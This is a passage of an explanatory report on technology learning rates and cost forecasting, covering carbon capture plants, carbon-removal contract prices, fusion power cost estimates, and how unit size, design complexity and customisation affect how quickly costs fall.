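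Petra Nova's capture and steam plants cost around $430 per tonne of planned annual capacity, based on the 1.4 million tonnes a year that IEEFA says the project was originally expected to capture. Boundary Dam's capture plant cost US$800–900 per tonne at the exchange rates of the time. Petra Nova, the later plant, was therefore about half as expensive per tonne. These two plants cannot establish a trend in either direction, however, because Petra Nova was also larger, used a different company's process and was built in a region with many experienced industrial contractors.

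A second plant from the same owners would have been a better test, but co-owner NRG had no firm plans for one when Petra Nova opened, according to E&E News' *After Petra Nova, what's next for NRG and carbon capture?*. The project depended on income from the extra oil, and the owners suspended it in 2020 when the oil price crashed. A fire at the coal unit in 2022 delayed the restart, so the plant was idle for about three years. Low demand for capture plants seems at least as important a reason why costs have not fallen as any failure to learn from the plants.

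### Prices for removing carbon dioxide from the air

A newer industry sells carbon removal, which takes carbon dioxide out of the atmosphere instead of preventing emissions. *Carbon dioxide removal prices and the challenge of emissions trading system integration* (Meissner, Burke and Taschini, 2026) combines five sets of sales records covering 43 million tonnes of contracted removal. It includes only methods that should store carbon for centuries or longer. By the end of 2025, sellers had delivered 1.2% of what they had contracted.

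The main methods in their data include bioenergy with capture, which burns plant material for energy and stores the carbon dioxide, and direct air capture, which uses machines to remove the gas from the air. Biochar is a charcoal-like material that stores carbon in soil. Alkalinity enhancement adds minerals to rivers or seas so they absorb more carbon dioxide. The three economists had prices for about 10 million tonnes.

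| Method | Deals with prices | Tonnes with prices | Mean price per tonne | Expected learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bioenergy with capture | 21 | 1.65 million | $329 | 8% |
| Direct air capture | 143 | 0.81 million | $1,001 | near zero or negative |
| Biochar | 748 | 1.08 million | $184 | negative |
| Alkalinity enhancement | 36 | 0.32 million | $1,152 | 8% |
| All methods, including others | 2,264 | 10.1 million | $474 | 1% |

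The learning rate of 1% is based mostly on prices for future delivery, so it does not necessarily mean that costs have hardly begun to fall. Meissner and colleagues call their results "expected" learning rates for this reason. A forward price reflects the savings the seller expects to make before delivery. Suppose a company expects its costs to fall from $1,000 a tonne today to $500 in 2030. If it sells 2030 deliveries for $500 both this year and next, its price does not change, and an analyst would calculate a learning rate of zero even though the company expects its costs to halve.

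The measure of experience has a similar problem, because these companies have removed very little carbon dioxide so far. They have delivered half a million tonnes, while the report's total for contracted tonnes, including the latest deals, is 45 million. Companies learn by building and running plants, so counting contracted tonnes as experience would credit them with about 6.5 doublings of production that had not yet happened.

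The calculation is also unclear. The report first gives the standard formula, in which price depends on quantity, but its equation for the data relates the tonnes in each deal to that deal's price. If the economists ran it that way, the result reflects whether large orders are cheaper than small ones, not whether prices fall as the industry grows. The overall rate also combines methods with very different prices, so a shift in sales from biochar to bioenergy would raise the average price even if neither became more expensive. The encouraging 8% rate for bioenergy is based on 21 deals, which cover about 6% of the tonnes buyers have contracted.

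Meissner and colleagues think the rates are low because financing is expensive, demand is fragmented and companies have built too little to benefit from economies of scale. They also suggest that some early sellers charged too little and raised their prices as they discovered their true costs, which would be another case of estimates becoming more realistic. For biochar, they attribute rising prices partly to stronger demand and more expensive raw materials, neither of which is much evidence of how well producers are learning.

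The prices are still evidence of what the industry expects. Companies that expected their costs to fall rapidly by 2030 could win customers by offering much lower prices for delivery then, but most direct air capture companies have not done so. Demand is also fragile, because Microsoft accounted for 90% of all tonnes contracted and has since paused its purchases. The pause makes it less likely that companies will build the plants they could learn from.

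### A forecast from the parts of the machine

Direct air capture is the hardest of these cases to forecast, because air contains only about 0.04% carbon dioxide, roughly a hundredth of the concentration in a gas plant's exhaust. In *Considering technology characteristics to project future costs of direct air capture* (2024), Katrin Sievert, Tobias Schmidt and Bjarne Steffen divided three designs into components and gave each component a learning rate based on its complexity and how much builders would have to adapt it to each site. In a forecast like this, mature parts such as compressors improve slowly, while new ones can improve faster.

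They projected costs of $341 to $374 per tonne, depending on the design, once the industry can remove a billion tonnes a year. The uncertainty ranges run from $226 to $835. Even the lowest central estimate is about four times the 2025 carbon price in the European Union, which Meissner and colleagues estimate at around $84.

This forecast is less at odds with the contract prices than it appears. Suppose the industry starts with a capacity of half a million tonnes a year, about one large plant. Reaching a billion tonnes a year takes 11 doublings. Cutting the mean price from today's $1,001 to about $350 over those doublings would require an average learning rate of about 9%. At 1%, the price would still be about $900. Contracts for delivery around 2030 cover only the first few doublings, when a 9% rate would produce modest savings that delays and early underpricing could easily cancel out.

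Forecasting the cost of each component separately avoids fitting a curve to almost no data, but it relies on learning rates from other technologies. It can also miss problems that arise only when the components work together. An analyst who had priced Boundary Dam's absorber, compressor and heat exchangers separately would not have learned that impurities in the exhaust would spoil the amine.

### The example of sulphur scrubbers

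The most hopeful precedent for carbon capture is the scrubber, which power stations already use to remove sulphur dioxide, a cause of acid rain, from their exhaust gas. It sprays the gas with a mixture of water and limestone. Like a carbon capture plant, a scrubber is a large piece of chemical equipment at the back of a power station, and owners would rarely install one without a law or a subsidy.

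Scrubbers became more expensive after American utilities began installing them in large numbers in the 1970s. Many early units clogged, corroded and broke down, so builders added spare equipment and better materials, as SaskPower did forty years later. Costs then fell as designs became more reliable and needed fewer spares. In *Use of experience curves to estimate the future cost of power plants …* (2007), Edward Rubin, Sonia Yeh and colleagues estimated a learning rate of 11% for the capital cost of scrubbers and 22% for their operating cost. They used these rates to project the cost of carbon capture equipment. Positive learning rates for power plants with CCS have generally come from analogies like this one, because there was no fleet of plants to measure.

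The early rise in the cost of scrubbers was temporary, but that does not mean such rises usually are. American reactors also became more expensive early on, and their costs never came back down. Clean-air laws in the United States, Japan and Germany created steady demand for scrubbers, so manufacturers could correct their mistakes in the next order. Carbon capture has lacked that steady demand and has relied on occasional grants and a volatile oil price.

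Carbon capture also needs a lot of energy. Petra Nova used about 35 megawatts of electricity and up to 500,000 pounds of steam an hour to treat the exhaust from 240 megawatts of coal power. Better solvents can reduce that demand, but only to a physical minimum, and building more capture plants does not lower the price of fuel. As the equipment becomes cheaper, energy will make up more of the total cost, which will then fall more slowly.

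The hundredfold expansion in even the low-CCS scenarios is about 6.6 doublings. If the whole cost of capture fell by 11% per doubling, the rate Rubin and colleagues found for scrubber equipment, it would end up a little more than half lower. At the 1% rate in the carbon-removal contracts, it would end up about 6% lower.

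## Fusion and large demonstration plants: forecasting without a record

Fusion reactors would generate electricity by joining light atomic nuclei, usually deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Nobody has sold a fusion power plant, so forecasters have to guess both what the first one will cost and how quickly later ones will become cheaper. They call the first commercial plant of a design "first-of-a-kind" and a later one, built once the design and its suppliers have settled, "nth-of-a-kind".

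Analysts usually estimate the cost of later plants from the cost of the first by assuming a learning rate. If the first plant costs $10 billion and the learning rate is 10%, the eighth costs about $7.3 billion. Any error in the starting figure carries through to every later plant. If the first plant actually costs $20 billion, the eighth costs about $14.6 billion, even if the assumed learning rate is right.

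### Why early estimates are too low

In the 1970s, cost estimates for plants that would make liquid fuel from coal and shale kept rising much faster than inflation. The U.S. Department of Energy paid RAND, an American research institute, to find out why. Merrow, Phillips and Myers (1981), in *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants*, analysed confidential records of 44 chemical, oil and minerals plants in North America, most of which used new technology. They had 106 cost estimates for 40 of the plants, made at different project stages. They removed the effects of inflation, outside events such as strikes, and owners' decisions to change a plant's capacity or products. They then divided each estimate by the plant's actual cost.

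| Stage of the estimate | Accuracy that estimators usually expected | Average estimate, as a share of actual cost | Range within one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest, during research | ±40% | 49% | 27–72% |
| Second | ±30% | 62% | 40–85% |
| Third | ±20% | 78% | 63–92% |
| Fourth | ±10% | 83% | 71–95% |
| Latest, with engineering complete | ±5% | 93% | 85–101% |

The earliest estimates averaged about half the final cost, but the errors varied so much that doubling an early estimate is not a reliable correction. By these figures, a plant with an early estimate of $1 billion could easily cost anywhere from $1.4 billion to $3.7 billion.

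Merrow and colleagues found that most of the variation in cost overruns depended on how much of the technology was new, how well the company had defined the project and its site, and how many process steps the plant linked together. Inflation, new regulations, bad weather and strikes, which companies often blamed, were not the main causes. An estimator can only price what engineers have already designed. As the engineers learn more about a new process, they may find that it needs an extra cleaning step or a vessel made of a more expensive alloy.

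In the second six months after start-up, more than half of the plants also produced less than their owners had planned. Boundary Dam later had a similar shortfall, capturing less carbon dioxide than SaskPower had expected.

The sample may understate the problem, because it contains only plants that companies finished and were willing to discuss. None was a fusion plant, but a fusion plant would combine new technology, an unfamiliar site and many linked systems. If the first one costs twice its estimate and the learning rate is 8%, builders will need to build more than 300 plants to bring the cost down to the original estimate.

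### ITER and Kemper County

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, is a joint project of the European Union, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. When the members signed their agreement in 2006, they expected construction to cost about €5 billion and the machine to start in 2016. In 2022 engineers found that sections of the reactor vessel did not fit together precisely enough and that some cooling pipes had cracked. In 2024 ITER's managers moved the start of research to 2034 and the first use of deuterium and tritium to 2039, and said the new plan would add about €5 billion to the cost. The total is now more than €20 billion, but nobody has an exact figure because the members supply most of the parts and keep their own accounts.

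Assembly has gone better since then. By late November 2026 crews had installed seven of the nine modules that form the reactor's core, and they plan to install the last two by the middle of 2027, according to Xinhua's *세계 최대 '인공태양' 건설 '착착'...내년 2분기 토카막 모듈 설치 완료 예정* (2026). The sixth went in almost six months ahead of the revised schedule, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). Crews may be getting better with practice, since the modules are much alike. But the seventh was harder to install because it had to fit between two others with less than five centimetres to spare on each side, as Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) reported.

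The Kemper County power plant in Mississippi was a commercial project. Mississippi Power, the local utility, planned to turn lignite, a soft brown coal, into gas, remove about 65% of the carbon dioxide and burn the gas in turbines. In 2010 the budget was under $3 billion, and the plant was due to open in 2014. The turbines were standard and started on time using natural gas. The equipment for making gas from coal was new at that scale and never ran reliably. By June 2017 the project had cost about $7.5 billion, and the company gave up on coal. The plant still burns natural gas.

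### Overruns and negative learning

Learning is negative when each unit costs more than the ones before it, regardless of its budget. ITER and Kemper County both went far over budget, but nobody built a second of either, so there is no later unit to compare them with and no way to measure learning. Even in a series of plants, overruns don't establish that learning is negative. If three plants are budgeted at $4 billion each and cost $8 billion, $7 billion and $6 billion, costs are falling although every plant has a large overrun. Learning can also be negative without any overruns, as when three plants are budgeted at $4 billion, $5 billion and $6 billion and built for exactly those amounts.

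*How Big Things Get Done* (2023), by Bent Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner, lists average cost overruns by type of project. Nuclear power plants exceed their budgets by 120% on average, hydroelectric dams by 75%, fossil-fuel power plants by 16%, wind farms by 13% and solar farms by 1%. The nuclear figure is well above the median of 65% that Gilbert and colleagues reported, probably because a few very large overruns raise the average.

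A small overrun shows only that builders knew what a plant would cost, not that costs are falling. Solar farms have small overruns and falling costs. Fossil-fuel plants also stay fairly close to their budgets, but American coal plants became more expensive around 1980.

Overrun data can still improve forecasts of fusion costs by correcting the starting figure. If fusion plants overran like nuclear ones, a first plant budgeted at $10 billion would cost $22 billion on average. British planners already make such corrections for the Spherical Tokamak for Energy Production (STEP), the country's planned prototype fusion plant. Since there are no fusion plants to compare it with, they use overruns from nuclear reactors, large scientific facilities, space missions and transport projects, according to *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard*. It is uncertain whether fusion will overrun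 like any of these.

The same paper describes the National Compact Stellarator Experiment, an American fusion machine. Outside experts had checked its early cost estimates, but its builders badly underestimated how hard the unusual parts would be to make. Costs rose so far that the project was cancelled.

### How fusion studies fill the gap

Most published cost estimates are for tokamaks, doughnut-shaped machines that hold the hot fuel in place with magnets. In *Can Fusion Energy be cost-competitive and commercially viable?* (2023), Lindley, Roulstone and colleagues assumed a learning rate of 10%, based on data from other energy technologies. At that rate, the tenth plant would cost 30% less than the first, and the seventy-fifth 48% less. At 2%, the savings would be about 6% and 12%.

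Some of the cost difference between early and later plants does not come from learning. Lindley and colleagues cite an estimate, based on ITER's costs, of $30,000 per kilowatt for a demonstration plant, $12,000 for the first commercial plant and $9,000 for a mature one. Most of the fall occurs because the commercial plants' costs do not include the demonstration plant's research programme. An analyst who treated the demonstration plant and the first commercial plant as successive units would calculate a learning rate of 60%, which could not continue.

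The UK Atomic Energy Authority's design software handles the gap more simply. It multiplies the first-of-a-kind cost of the novel parts by a single factor, which covers everything from better manufacturing to established suppliers (Foster, Lux and colleagues, 2024, *Extrapolating Costs to Commercial Fusion Power Plants*). This method makes it easy to see how much a forecast depends on the assumed saving, but it cannot show whether the saving is realistic.

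*Techno-Economic Analysis of Fusion Power Plants* (Araiinejad, 2026) applies Wright's law to one major expense, the fabrication of reactor parts. The projected cost falls from $1,000 per kilogram to about $159, close to the $150 that ordinary welding and forging cost. That similarity makes the final cost plausible, but it doesn't support the projected speed of the decline. The estimate assumes that the industry will have built about 100 gigawatts of fusion plants by 2050. At 350 megawatts per plant, that is almost 290 plants, or about eight doublings if each plant counts as one unit. The fabrication cost would then have to fall by about 20% per doubling, as fast as the cost of batteries.

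For other parts of the plant, Araiinejad uses the same 1980s reactor database as Eash-Gates and Forsyth. Araiinejad uses the database's typical plant to represent a first-of-a-kind fusion plant, and its well-run plant, which cost about half as much, to represent an nth-of-a-kind one. But the builders of typical American reactors in the 1980s had decades of experience, so their plants were not first-of-a-kind. Forsyth and colleagues attributed most of the typical plant's extra cost to rework and low productivity. Araiinejad therefore assumes that fusion companies will reach a standard that most American reactor builders did not.

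Even with these favourable assumptions, Araiinejad estimates that a mature fusion plant would cost $8,171 to $22,180 per kilowatt and its electricity $140 to $550 per megawatt-hour, compared with $93 to $158 per megawatt-hour for new fission plants. The lower fusion figures depend on regulators treating fusion much like a non-nuclear technology.

### An estimate from fusion's characteristics

To find a better basis for the learning rate, researchers at ETH Zurich asked experts to rate fusion plants on unit size, design complexity and customisation, meaning how far builders must adapt each plant to its site and user. In other technologies, high ratings on these characteristics tend to go with slow learning. According to Maize (2026), in *Fusion Fantasy (Nature Energy report)*, the experts rated fusion plants as "inherently large in unit size, extremely complex in design" and in need of moderate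 to high customisation.

The researchers inferred a learning rate of 2–8% from these ratings, whereas earlier fusion studies had assumed 8–20%. Lingxi Tang, the lead author, told the IET, a British engineering institution, that theirs was the first "evidence-backed range" for fusion plants. Tang, Noll and colleagues summarised their 2026 journal article in *Nuclear energy*, which concludes that the leading magnetic and laser designs are unlikely to become competitive. It advises governments not to rely on fusion or fund it as a core part of future clean energy systems unless designs with different characteristics emerge.

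Projected costs depend heavily on the choice of learning rate. The table starts from $12,000 per kilowatt, the cost Lindley and colleagues cite for a first commercial plant.

| Learning rate | Cost after 5 doublings (32 plants) | Cost after 10 doublings (1,024 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $10,800 per kW | $9,800 per kW |
| 8% | $7,900 per kW | $5,200 per kW |
| 20% | $3,900 per kW | $1,300 per kW |

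Lindley and colleagues think fusion will have to produce electricity for about $80–100 per megawatt-hour to compete after 2040. Their advanced large design comes close to that at a capital cost of about $5,700 per kilowatt. If the capital cost started at $12,000 per kilowatt, a learning rate of 20% would bring it down to $5,700 by the tenth plant. A rate of 8% would take about 450 plants, and at 2% the industry would never build enough. If each plant had a capacity of one gigawatt, 450 of them would exceed the combined capacity of all the world's nuclear reactors today.

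A range of 2–8% is more defensible than one chosen for convenience, but it is still a prediction based on other technologies. The experts were rating plants that nobody has built or tried to mass-produce. Even the low end may be too optimistic, because costs rose for French and American reactors, which were also large and complex. If fusion matched the French learning rate of about minus 13%, the $12,000 plant would cost about $22,000 after five doublings.

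The starting cost is even less certain than the learning rate. Maize reports that cost estimates in the ETH Zurich study range from $1,400 to $43,000 per kilowatt, a 31-fold difference. Even at a 20% learning rate, costs would take about 15 doublings to fall from the top of that range to the bottom. A plant starting at $1,400 per kilowatt would hardly need to get cheaper, while one starting at $43,000 would still cost about $14,000 per kilowatt after five doublings at that rate. The conclusion that fusion is unlikely to compete therefore depends on high early costs as well as slow learning.

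### The comparison with solar

Egemen Kolemen, a fusion researcher at Princeton, has replied that analysts once misjudged solar power in the same way. They did, and the same could happen with fusion, particularly if its designs change. But solar companies had been selling panels for decades, so analysts could have plotted the falling prices, whereas fusion has no price record. Forecasts can also be wrong in the other direction. The manufacturers who sold turnkey reactors in the 1960s were far too optimistic about fission.

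Andrew Lo, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), expects fusion to become cheaper with practice, as other advanced technologies have. He told MIT Sloan, the university's business school, that sequencing a human genome had become a million times cheaper in about 25 years, and that fusion would follow the same pattern, but "maybe not to the same degree". That qualification is important because a sequencing machine can read many genomes and a laboratory can buy a better one within a few years, while a fusion plant might take a decade to build.

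### Smaller and different plants

Tang and colleagues' conclusion does not rule out designs that are easier to repeat. The American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems is trying to make tokamaks smaller by using high-temperature superconducting magnets, according to the trade magazine POWER. The magnets' stronger fields can hold the fuel in a smaller space, and smaller parts are easier to make in factories.

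Lindley and colleagues compared building 15 gigawatts of capacity as ten large plants or as 75 small ones of 200 megawatts each. Before any learning, the small plants cost 2.1 to 2.3 times as much per kilowatt. At a learning rate of 10%, the small programme costs about $160 billion, against $100 billion for the large one. The two programmes would cost the same only if both had a learning rate of about 23–25%.

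The better argument for small plants is that their costs might fall faster as more are built. If each doubling of the number built cut costs by 15% for small plants and 5% for large ones, the seventy-fifth small plant would cost about the same per kilowatt as the tenth large one, or slightly less. Small plants might also take four or five years to build instead of eight to ten, which would save interest. And investors could stop after one plant that cost $1.5 billion, compared with around $10 billion for a large one.

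Plants can also be too small. A fusion plant needs a lot of electricity to run its heating and cooling systems. In Foster and colleagues' model, a 100-megawatt plant can sell only about 17% of the electricity it generates, while a 1,200-megawatt plant can sell 42%. Mostly for this reason, electricity from a 500-megawatt plant costs about 70% less than from a 100-megawatt one. Learning at a rate of 20% would take more than five doublings to save as much. Going above 1,200 megawatts brings little further gain, and the model leaves out the extra complexity of a larger machine, so the best size is probably somewhere in between.

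Published cost estimates for small plants differ widely. Lindley and colleagues found figures of about $30,000 and $34,500 per kilowatt for first plants of around 200 megawatts. The estimate in another study was only $5,600 per kilowatt for a 70-megawatt plant, which Lindley and colleagues thought might be optimistic.

Other companies are trying different methods, such as magneto-inertial machines, which compress fuel that a magnetic field already holds in place. In the studies Araiinejad compares, these machines are consistently among the cheapest per megawatt. But those studies are less detailed than Araiinejad's own tokamak estimate, which has more than 200 cost items. The RAND study found that rough estimates leave out more, so some of the apparent advantage may disappear as engineers work out the designs.

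### Current work on costs

Newer cost models are designed to show how uncertain their estimates are. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* describes software that uses the same list of cost accounts for every type of fusion plant. The software combines uncertainty about material prices, the maturity of each technology and the learning rate into a range of possible costs. According to the paper, fusion learning curves are "poorly constrained" because no plants have been built. Industry reports reviewed in the paper project that electricity from the first commercial plants in the 2030s will cost $150–200 per megawatt-hour, with $60–100 plausible only after much learning and expansion.

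Researchers at MIT have taken another approach with "economic Q", a measure of whether a fusion plant could pay for itself. It accounts for factors such as construction costs and the price of energy, according to nuclear-news' *Could nuclear fusion become economically viable?* (2026), which relays a Financial Times column. A company can use such a measure to work out how cheap its plant must be, even if nobody can yet predict what the plant will cost.

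### Where fusion projects stand

No fusion reactor has yet produced more power than it consumes. John Holdren, a physicist and former science adviser to President Obama, describes the gap in the Belfer Center's *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2024, updated January 2026). The best result from a tokamak came in 2023, when the Joint European Torus in Britain produced 11.6 megawatts of fusion power for six seconds. That could have generated about 7 megawatts of electricity, but the machine was using about 500 megawatts.

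The most powerful laser experiment, at the National Ignition Facility in California, has produced more energy than its lasers delivered to the fuel. But Holdren estimates that its best shot would have yielded about an eightieth of the electricity it used. The facility can fire at most two shots a day, while a power plant would need about ten a second. Each fuel pellet costs around $10,000, according to Holdren's last information, and would have to cost a few cents. At a learning rate of 20%, reducing the price that far would take more than 50 doublings of cumulative production, so pellet makers will need a completely different manufacturing process.

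Investors are more optimistic. The more than 50 private fusion companies raised $4.5 billion in the year to summer 2026, and in July Canada's General Fusion became the first to list its shares on a stock exchange. Helion Energy, an American company, heated its fuel to 150 million degrees in February, Fortune reported. Helion has promised Microsoft 50 megawatts of power in 2028 and was still keeping to that date in September, according to TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026). Another American company, Pacific Fusion, has begun building a test facility in New Mexico. Commonwealth is building a demonstration tokamak, SPARC, and has agreed to sell Google 200 megawatts from a later plant in Virginia.

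Government programmes are moving more slowly. *Tenders opened for nuclear fusion programme* (nuclear-news, 2026) reports that Britain invited bids in November 2026 for £138 million of work on STEP, including its fuel system and the blanket that will produce tritium. STEP should be complete around 2040 and is meant to prove that the technology works, not to produce cheap electricity. Lindley and colleagues expect the demonstration plants of the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea around 2045–2050, and commercial plants based on them in the late 2050s or later. Holdren would bet against a successful commercial reactor before 2050.

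## Unit size, design complexity and customisation: how solar panels and batteries differ

Solar modules and battery cells are small, standard products that factories make by the million, while a reactor is a large, complex plant that crews assemble on site. The ETH Zurich forecast for fusion relies on these differences in unit size, design complexity and customisation. If these traits cause the differences in learning rates, forecasters can use them for technologies that have no cost record. Such forecasts are much weaker if the traits only describe, in hindsight, which technologies became cheaper.

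### Unit size

Unit size is the capacity or cost of the smallest complete item that someone builds or buys. One gigawatt of capacity takes a single large reactor or 2.5 million solar panels of 400 watts each. Building that much gives the reactor's builders one finished unit, while the panel makers have doubled their cumulative output 21 times since their first panel. A panel factory can also try a change on one day's output and drop it if it fails, whereas a reactor builder has to wait for the next plant to try something different.

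*Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization* (Wilson, Grubler and colleagues, 2020) compared energy technologies ranging from household devices to power stations and found that those with smaller units had higher learning rates. Unit size accounted for about a third of the variation in these rates.

The usual learning rate can exaggerate this pattern, because it measures experience in megawatts. Cumulative capacity doubles whether an industry builds twice as many units or the same number at twice the size, and a larger unit is often cheaper per kilowatt without any learning. Pratama, Gidden and colleagues (2025), in *Learning, economies of scale, and knowledge gap effects on power generation technology*, separate the two effects. In simplified form, their equation is

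cost per kilowatt = C₁ × N^(−b) × (S ÷ S₁)^(−a)

where C₁ is the first unit's cost per kilowatt, N is the number of units built, S is the size of the latest unit and S₁ the size of the first. The constant b measures learning and a measures economies of scale.

American and other coal plants show how much correcting for unit size can matter. In the data in Healey (2015), *Separating Economies of Scale and Learning Effects in Technology Cost Improvements*, the average plant grew from 14.5 megawatts in 1913 to 467 in 2000, while cost per kilowatt fell by about 24%. On Healey's middle estimate of *a* for coal, 0.15, this growth alone should have cut the cost by about 41%. Other factors must have raised it by more than a quarter, so the overall fall is not evidence of learning.

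The same correction for reactor size makes the French nuclear record look worse. Healey's middle estimate for nuclear plants, 0.245, implies that the growth of French reactors from 900 to 1,450 megawatts should have cut cost per kilowatt by about 11%. Instead, overnight costs rose by about two-thirds, and they would have risen by about 85% if reactor size had stayed constant. However, published estimates for nuclear plants vary so widely that some imply larger reactors cost more per kilowatt.

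Wilson and colleagues also calculated learning rates per doubling of the number of units, after removing economies of scale. Unit size again accounted for about a third of the variation, so the pattern is not just a side effect of units getting larger. However, judging by the significance levels they report, this comparison covers only about 15 technologies, half as many as the first.

Nuclear power and sulphur scrubbers had negative learning rates in both comparisons. Rubin, Yeh and colleagues, however, estimated a positive rate of 11% for the capital cost of scrubbers. The difference may come from how much of the early cost increase each series includes.

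*Evaluating the Role of Unit Size in Learning-by-Doing of Energy Technologies* (Sweerts, Detz and van der Zwaan, 2020) collects published learning rates for 41 technologies. In these data, the learning rate rises by 1.5 percentage points for each tenfold reduction in unit size. The fitted line gives rates above 17% for units smaller than 10 kilowatts and below 11% for units larger than 100 megawatts. If two technologies start at the same cost, the one with an 11% learning rate is more than four times as expensive as the one with a 17% rate after 20 doublings of cumulative capacity, which is growth from one megawatt to about a million.

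But unit size accounts for only 22% of the variation in this sample, and it partly reflects the type of technology. Appliances, vehicles and other devices that use energy have an average learning rate of 20%, compared with 14% for storage and 10% for energy supply. Eight of the ten technologies with rates above 20% are devices that use energy. Air conditioners may have become cheaper quickly because they are small, or because they are consumer goods that many companies compete to sell. Sweerts and colleagues acknowledge that fitting each group separately raises doubts about comparing the groups.

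### Wind turbines

Wind turbines became larger and cheaper over the same decades, which seems to contradict the idea that small units have an advantage. Longer blades sweep a larger area and catch more energy, so a large turbine can be cheaper per kilowatt than a small one even without any learning by its makers.

Pratama and colleagues found this combination in offshore wind. A standard experience curve fitted to their data gives a slightly negative learning rate, compared with Meissner and Burke's benchmark of about 8%. When they separated the effect of turbine numbers from that of turbine size, costs rose with the number of turbines installed but fell significantly as turbines grew. Developers were also moving into deeper water farther from shore, so the rise need not mean that installers became worse at their work.

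Healey's figures suggest that turbine size explains less of the fall in wind power costs elsewhere. His middle estimate implies that a turbine ten times as large costs about 19% less per kilowatt. He found estimates in earlier studies ranging from a somewhat larger saving to a cost increase, so a large fall in the cost of wind power must have had other causes as well.

An industry can also increase the size of its units too quickly. Engineers need experience with one size before they can build the next size up economically, which Pratama and colleagues call the "knowledge gap". Savings from growth also stop once turbines approach their practical size limit, even if a forecaster has mistaken those savings for learning and projected them into the future.

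Wind turbines are much smaller than reactors. A one-gigawatt wind farm with five-megawatt turbines repeats the same installation 200 times, and a larger farm mostly adds more of the same turbines. This may be why Wilson and colleagues, using data on 350 electricity projects, found that cost overruns tended to grow with the size of nuclear, hydroelectric and thermal plants but to shrink with the size of wind and solar farms.

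### Design complexity

Design complexity is how many parts a product has and how far a change in one forces changes in others. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) presents a simple mathematical model of why this complexity should slow learning.

In the model, a product has many parts, each with its own cost. An inventor picks a part at random and redesigns it together with every part that depends on it. Each redesigned part gets a new random cost. The inventor keeps the new design only if the total cost of those parts falls.

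Suppose a new version of a part is equally likely to cost anything between 0 and 1, and every part now costs 0.2. If the inventor can change one part alone, the chance of finding a cheaper version is 20%. If two parts have to change together, their new costs must add up to less than 0.4, and the chance is only 8%. One new part may be cheaper while the other is so much more expensive that the inventor has to reject both.

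| Parts that change together | Chance of improvement when each costs 0.2 | Chance when each costs 0.1 | Long-run learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 50% |
| 2 | 8% | 2% | 29% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 0.45% | 21% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 0.11% | 16% |

With three linked parts, halving the cost makes the next improvement eight times harder to find. Each further halving therefore takes about eight times as many attempts, or three doublings, which gives a learning rate of 21% per doubling of attempts. In general, the exponent b in the experience curve equals 1 ÷ (γ × d), where d is the number of parts that change together and γ measures how hard it is to improve a single part. In the table, γ is 1.

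Having more parts lengthens the early period in which a product's costs hardly change, so learning could appear to have stalled if its makers have built only a few. The total number of parts does not affect the long-run rate at which costs fall.

Some parts of a real product are easier to change than others. In the model, the part that is hardest to improve eventually accounts for most of the cost and limits how quickly the whole product gets cheaper. If most parts can change in pairs but one can change only in a group of four, the long-run learning rate is 16% instead of 29%. Costs also fall erratically, with long flat periods and occasional large drops. When many parts are equally hard to improve, small savings arrive more regularly.

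The model explains slow learning better than nuclear power's cost record, because the inventor in the model never has to accept a change that raises costs. Even with ten linked parts, the learning rate is about 7%. Reactor builders did have to accept more expensive designs. Complexity probably made each design change more expensive by requiring further changes elsewhere in the plant, but it did not create the demand for the original change.

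The model's horizontal axis shows attempts at improvement rather than units built. McNerney and colleagues note that cumulative production is only one possible proxy for those attempts. A panel factory can make many attempts in a month, while a reactor company may make a few in a decade, so small units and simple designs reinforce each other. The model also leaves out what engineers already know and assumes that links between parts never change.

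McNerney and colleagues proposed testing their theory by mapping the links in real products and comparing the results with historical learning rates. This is hard because γ is difficult to measure and its value depends on how finely the product is divided into parts. An engineer who treats a car's electrical system as one part will count fewer links than one who lists every wire.

### Computer chips

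A modern chip contains billions of transistors, yet the cost of computing has fallen faster than that of almost anything else. McNerney and colleagues include transistors, solar cells, ethanol and coal plants among their examples of falling costs. Chips would contradict the theory if complexity meant only a large number of parts.

The key factor in the model is how many parts have to change together. Tobias Schmidt of ETH Zurich made a similar point in Roberts's interview with him and Abhishek Malhotra of the Indian Institute of Technology, *Which technologies get cheaper over time, and why?* He said a larger phone battery of the same voltage works without other changes, whereas longer blades can break a wind turbine that was not designed for them. Chip designers similarly reuse tested blocks of circuitry with fixed connections between them. Making transistors smaller also saves money on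 every chip, because the saving is repeated across billions of transistors.

This answer is only partly satisfying, because making a chip involves many closely linked steps, and a change in one can spoil the results of another. Schmidt told Roberts that his then-unpublished research with Malhotra suggested that fast learning needs some manufacturing complexity. A solar module takes hundreds of steps to make, each a chance to save money, whereas a stone axe takes perhaps five and leaves little to improve.

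That may be right, but it makes complexity less useful for forecasting. If complexity in the design slows learning and complexity in the factory helps it, an analyst can explain almost any outcome by choosing which to emphasise. The theory needs a rule, set in advance, for determining how much of each kind of complexity a technology has.

Chips also benefited from advances in physics and materials science. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) criticises earlier models, including McNerney and colleagues', for leaving out the exchange between science and technology. A discovery can improve many parts at once, which random trial and error would rarely do.

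### Customisation

In *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation* (2020), a review of published learning rates for low-carbon technologies, Malhotra and Schmidt classified technologies by design complexity and by customisation, which is the need to adapt each unit to its site, user or regulator. They placed the technologies on a grid with three levels of each, then divided the grid into three types.

Malhotra told Roberts that the idea came from his work on electricity in villages without a grid connection. Small, mass-produced solar lanterns had spread widely in Africa and Asia. Mini-grids, which supply a whole village from a shared system, often looked cheapest on paper but spread less easily. Each one needed its own generation, storage and wiring.

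Customisation slows learning because experience from one unit applies only partly to the next. Suppose a company's unit cost falls by 20% each time its cumulative output doubles. The 16th identical unit would cost 41% as much as the first. If the company instead built four units of each of four designs, and no experience carried over between them, the fourth unit of each design would cost 64% as much as the first of that design. In practice some experience usually carries over, as it did between Lockheed's TriStar models.

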